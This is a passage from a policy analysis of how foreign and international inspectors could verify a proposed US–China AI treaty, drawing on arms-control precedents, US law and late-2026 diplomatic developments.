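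Cloud companies also hold other people's confidential data, such as medical and bank records. The draft acknowledges that training data can include such information and restricts how the technical body may handle it. Customers who only run models at the site would want similar protection, and some might move their work elsewhere if foreign inspectors arrived.

### Interrupted service

The INF Treaty barred inspectors from interfering with work at a plant, and this rule seems to have been one of its more successful safeguards. Soviet inspectors at Magna checked hundreds of vehicles a week while the plant kept making rocket motors. But they worked at the gate and had no power to stop production.

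The MIRI draft does not require American or Chinese inspectors to give a reason for refusing a training run. A Chinese inspector could delay a run that the draft allows an American company to do, to help a Chinese competitor, or the reverse. The company's government could complain, and the other government would have five days to explain itself. If that didn't resolve the complaint, the Executive Council could act only by consensus, so the country at fault could block a remedy. A deadline for approving runs and a duty to give written reasons would reduce this risk.

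Operators may fear the order to switch off unverifiable chips even more. American and Chinese companies would have some protection, because each country can veto the technical body's decisions, apparently including an order to switch off its own chips. The veto might make the draft easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, but it weakens the rule in the two countries that have most of the dangerous chips. An operator in France or India would have no such protection unless its country joined the Council.

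### When one side hosts more sites

At Votkinsk and Magna, each country hosted one team and knew that if it mistreated the other's inspectors, its own could be treated the same way. This arrangement would be harder to reproduce for AI because computing capacity is unevenly distributed. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States has about 54 percent of the world's capacity.

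The table below is based on hypothetical numbers of very large sites, 20 in the United States and five in China, and the earlier estimate of 38 inspectors per site.

| Rule for placing residents | American sites covered | Chinese sites covered | Chinese inspectors needed | American inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every large site | 20 | 5 | 760 | 190 |
| The same number on each side | 5 | 5 | 190 | 190 |
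| The same share on each side (40%) | 8 | 2 | 304 | 76 |

Covering the same number of sites in each country would leave 15 American sites without resident inspectors. China would have little reason to feel reassured by this apparently fair arrangement, since any one of those sites could exceed a low ceiling within hours. Covering every site would give both countries similar assurance, but the United States would have to host four times as many foreigners as China. China would have to find 760 inspectors, which might also be difficult.

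Reciprocity could still discourage hosts from mistreating inspectors. If American officials harassed Chinese inspectors in Virginia, China could do the same to Americans at its five sites. This threat can work even if the two countries have different numbers of sites, as long as each government values what its own inspectors can learn. Reciprocity would protect secrets less well, because the country with the more advanced technology has more to lose from a leak and less to gain by stealing in return.

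Russia's years of one-sided hosting at Votkinsk suggest that a government may tolerate an unequal burden for a while if it gets something else from the treaty. The United States would have to carry the larger burden here, and Scher and colleagues concede that it would also give up its technological lead under their agreement. It would probably accept both only if its leaders thought unrestricted AI development was more dangerous.

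### Foreign owners and third countries

Data centers often belong to foreign companies. Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 data center projects outside the United States, worth about $360 billion in existing and planned investment. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, which accounted for 48 percent of the investment. Chinese companies operated 8 percent, which accounted for 5 percent of the investment.

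If investment is a fair guide to computing capacity, 54 percent of the world's capacity is in the United States, and American companies run 48 percent of the rest, or about 22 percent of the world total. The US government would therefore have some legal claim over roughly three-quarters of the world's capacity. This estimate is rough because the data end in 2024, Chinese projects are probably under-reported, and Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the investment.

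A government may have legal authority over a data center without being able to decide alone whether inspectors get in. The country where the data center stands has authority over its territory, while the operator's home country has authority over the company. If an American company ran a large site in Malaysia, for example, the US government could order the company to admit Chinese inspectors, but Malaysia would decide whether to give them visas. If Malaysia approved the inspections and the US government didn't, the company would face conflicting orders.

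Inspections under the INF Treaty needed the consent of host countries because American missiles were based in five Western European countries. In December 1987 the United States signed an agreement with Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, West Germany and Britain that allowed Soviet inspectors to visit the bases. Those countries were close American allies, and the visits were short. A country hosting a foreign company's data center might want more in return for accepting permanent inspection teams.

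The main reward for joining under the MIRI draft is access to chips. Member countries could keep and buy chips under supervision, while sales to other countries would be refused by default. Members of the Executive Council would pay the technical body's regular budget, so a third country would not have to contribute. But the Council could change the treaty without that country's consent, and the Council's first two members would be the governments whose inspectors were in its data centers. Some governments would probably see this as the great powers policing everyone else's computers.

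Taiwan would be especially difficult because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA inspects Taiwanese nuclear sites through an arrangement with Taiwan and the United States, even though Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency could make a similar arrangement for data centers. But the draft also requires Chinese government inspectors to approve some training runs in person, and Taiwan would be very unlikely to accept those inspectors.

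### What American law allows

A treaty cannot override the US Constitution, as the Supreme Court made clear in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, the U.S. government must get an administrative warrant if a company refuses a routine inspection. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause. These warrants work for a search that lasts a few days, but it is hard to see how a judge could use one to place foreign inspectors in a data center for years.

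The Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car scrapyards. Congress could try to add large data centers by licensing them and making inspection a condition of the licence. The NRC's resident inspectors already work at federally licensed nuclear plants. Without a similar law, the government would depend on the operator's consent.

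Hercules, which owned the Magna plant, was also a private company. But it made rocket motors for the American military, so the government had leverage as a customer. The government would have less leverage over a company that earns most of its money from sales to the public.

Companies might also demand compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could use its power to take property to bring chips together in monitored sites. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto it for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. Resident inspectors would intrude much more. But the Court said that its ruling would generally not affect health and safety inspections, or access that the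 government reasonably requires in return for a licence. A licensing law would therefore help the government with compensation claims as well as warrants.

American export controls are another obstacle. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States. A company might therefore need an export licence before a Chinese inspector could examine its code or hardware, unless the government created an exemption.

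These obstacles look surmountable if Congress supports the treaty, but they mean that a president's promise alone would not be enough to send in resident inspectors. The Chinese government would probably face little legal resistance from its own companies. Congress could also weaken the promise. The 1998 Act lets the president refuse any chemical weapons inspection that might threaten national security, although the Convention gives no such right.

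### National or international inspectors

The MIRI draft would use American and Chinese officials alongside an international technical body. Past treaties offer some guidance on the choice of inspectors. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts who does the inspecting, using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre of 99 arrangements for checking compliance with arms control agreements between 1959 and 2015.

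| Who inspects | Agreements between two countries | Agreements among several countries |
|---|---|---|
| The parties inspect each other | 58 | 20 |
| An international or joint body | 3 | 18 |
| Total arrangements | 61 | 38 |

In agreements between two countries, the parties inspect each other in 95 percent of the arrangements. Agreements among more countries use an institution almost half the time. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, suggest that this is because hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate, and because a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

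Chennery and colleagues also found that institutions run nine of the 13 arrangements for challenge inspections, but only 21 percent of all arrangements. They conclude that institutional credibility matters when one country accuses another. This is weak evidence, because the data cover what treaties allow, not whether those powers were used or worked. No country has used the challenge powers in the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another.

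The 99 arrangements are also far from independent, because many come from a few treaties between Washington and Moscow, which tended to copy earlier ones. Both papers came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and they give different numbers of agreements in the database, 31 and 33. The figures still make it likely that a US–China agreement would start with American and Chinese inspectors, but they don't show that this would be the best choice.

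Each government would trust its own inspectors more than international ones, but the host would have more reason to fear a foreign government's inspectors. An American inspector in China would report to a rival government that would want to know everything the inspector saw. IAEA inspectors have a duty to keep commercial secrets and can face criminal penalties for leaks. The MIRI draft would lose much of this protection because its international staff must pass all their information to both governments.

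International inspectors also depend on the host's cooperation. In September 2023 Iran barred several experienced IAEA inspectors, about a third of the core group working there, according to the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi. A host could similarly reject the few inspectors who understand its chips well enough to catch it cheating. A treaty could limit this by capping rejections or requiring a reason for each one.

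Any international agency would have trouble recruiting inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons agency earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Governments could lend experts to the agency, as they did in Iraq, but that would bring back the problem of divided loyalties.

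Argentina and Brazil have used a compromise since the early 1990s. Their joint nuclear agency sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants, and the IAEA also inspects both countries. The United States and China could place their inspectors in a joint agency with common secrecy rules, and add international staff at sites in third countries. Each side could then see the evidence for itself, and other countries would not have to admit officials who answered only to Washington or Beijing.

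Andersson Sundén and colleagues would rely less on resident inspectors. They propose a new international organisation that would monitor computing continuously from a distance and send inspectors to investigate anomalies or make routine visits to the largest sites. Hosts would probably accept this more readily, but remote monitoring isn't yet reliable enough to enforce a low ceiling on computing.

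### Lighter access for sensitive sites

Armies and intelligence agencies also use large computers, and they would be the least willing to let foreign inspectors in. Article VII of the MIRI draft therefore allows rules to vary by site. Sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreigners and stricter security during visits.

Scher and colleagues also give a practical reason for monitoring some sites more closely than others. A site that previously trained leading models could break the agreement more easily than one with older chips or slow connections. They acknowledge that different treatment "might hurt the viability of the agreement if it is viewed as unfair".

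Countries could complain of unequal treatment, as they have over nuclear inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material, but it places no such duty on the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers. The United States accepts some IAEA inspections voluntarily and can exclude activities that matter to its national security. The United States and China probably have the most military computing to protect, and the MIRI draft would give them a veto over the technical body that sets the rules. They could approve light monitoring for each other while denying other countries the same treatment.

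Lighter access could also leave a gap in the agreement. A military site with 10,000 connected H100s could break the draft's training limit in little more than a day. If inspectors could not enter, they would have to rely on recorders and other instruments, which are unproven and need people to check them for tampering.

A government could reduce the gap left by a military exemption without revealing what its military computers do. It could keep those computers in small groups with slow links, let inspectors check the cables while the servers stayed covered, and move ordinary AI work to other sites. Some military work would need faster connections, however, and the two governments would have to decide how many sites with those connections they could tolerate. An exemption would matter much less under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP.

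### What governments and companies agreed in late 2026

American AI companies became more open to outside scrutiny in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion...* (2026).

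Embedded evaluators, like resident inspectors, would be present while the company worked. But the company invites them, and its promise to do so gives no foreign government a right to enter or to see their findings. The arrangement could still be useful practice. If outsiders can work inside AI companies without leaking secrets, those companies may find it harder to argue that inspection is impossible, though this would not show that they could safely admit people working for a rival government.

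On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no legal force and gives China no right to check whether the companies comply.

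The United States and China had agreed a few days earlier to talk about AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which describe a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two descriptions are nearly identical except for the name of the dialogue.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A government could do both without letting a foreign official into a data center. Incident alerts also rely on each side to report its own problems, whereas resident inspectors are meant to catch what a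 host does not report.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit there, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. A treaty with foreign inspectors would almost certainly fall under that description.

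Trump sounded more flexible afterwards. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), he told reporters that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and had agreed on some joint guardrails. But he rejected rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Limits as strict as those in the MIRI draft would be hard to reconcile with that condition, because they would ban training runs that leading companies already carry out.

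Bessent reported the most specific result of the talks in an interview on 20 November, when he said both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. It would be much harder to verify than a limit on training, since an inspector in a data center could not tell whether an officer had approved a strike. In the same interview, Bessent said the United States had to stay ahead of China in AI.

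Fear of spying made foreign inspectors even harder to accept that month. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, after reports that American security services suspected a businesswoman he knew of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe company secrets had been compromised. A politician who proposed Chinese inspectors for the largest American data centers would have had to answer questions about the case.

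Some American politicians wanted to go much further than Trump. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. A domestic ban would not require Chinese inspectors, but Congress would probably want a way to check that China was doing the same.

Scher and colleagues expect governments to begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and only later accept a full agreement. The dialogue and the incident channel could be early steps toward one. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their dispute over American restrictions on AI chips was still unresolved.
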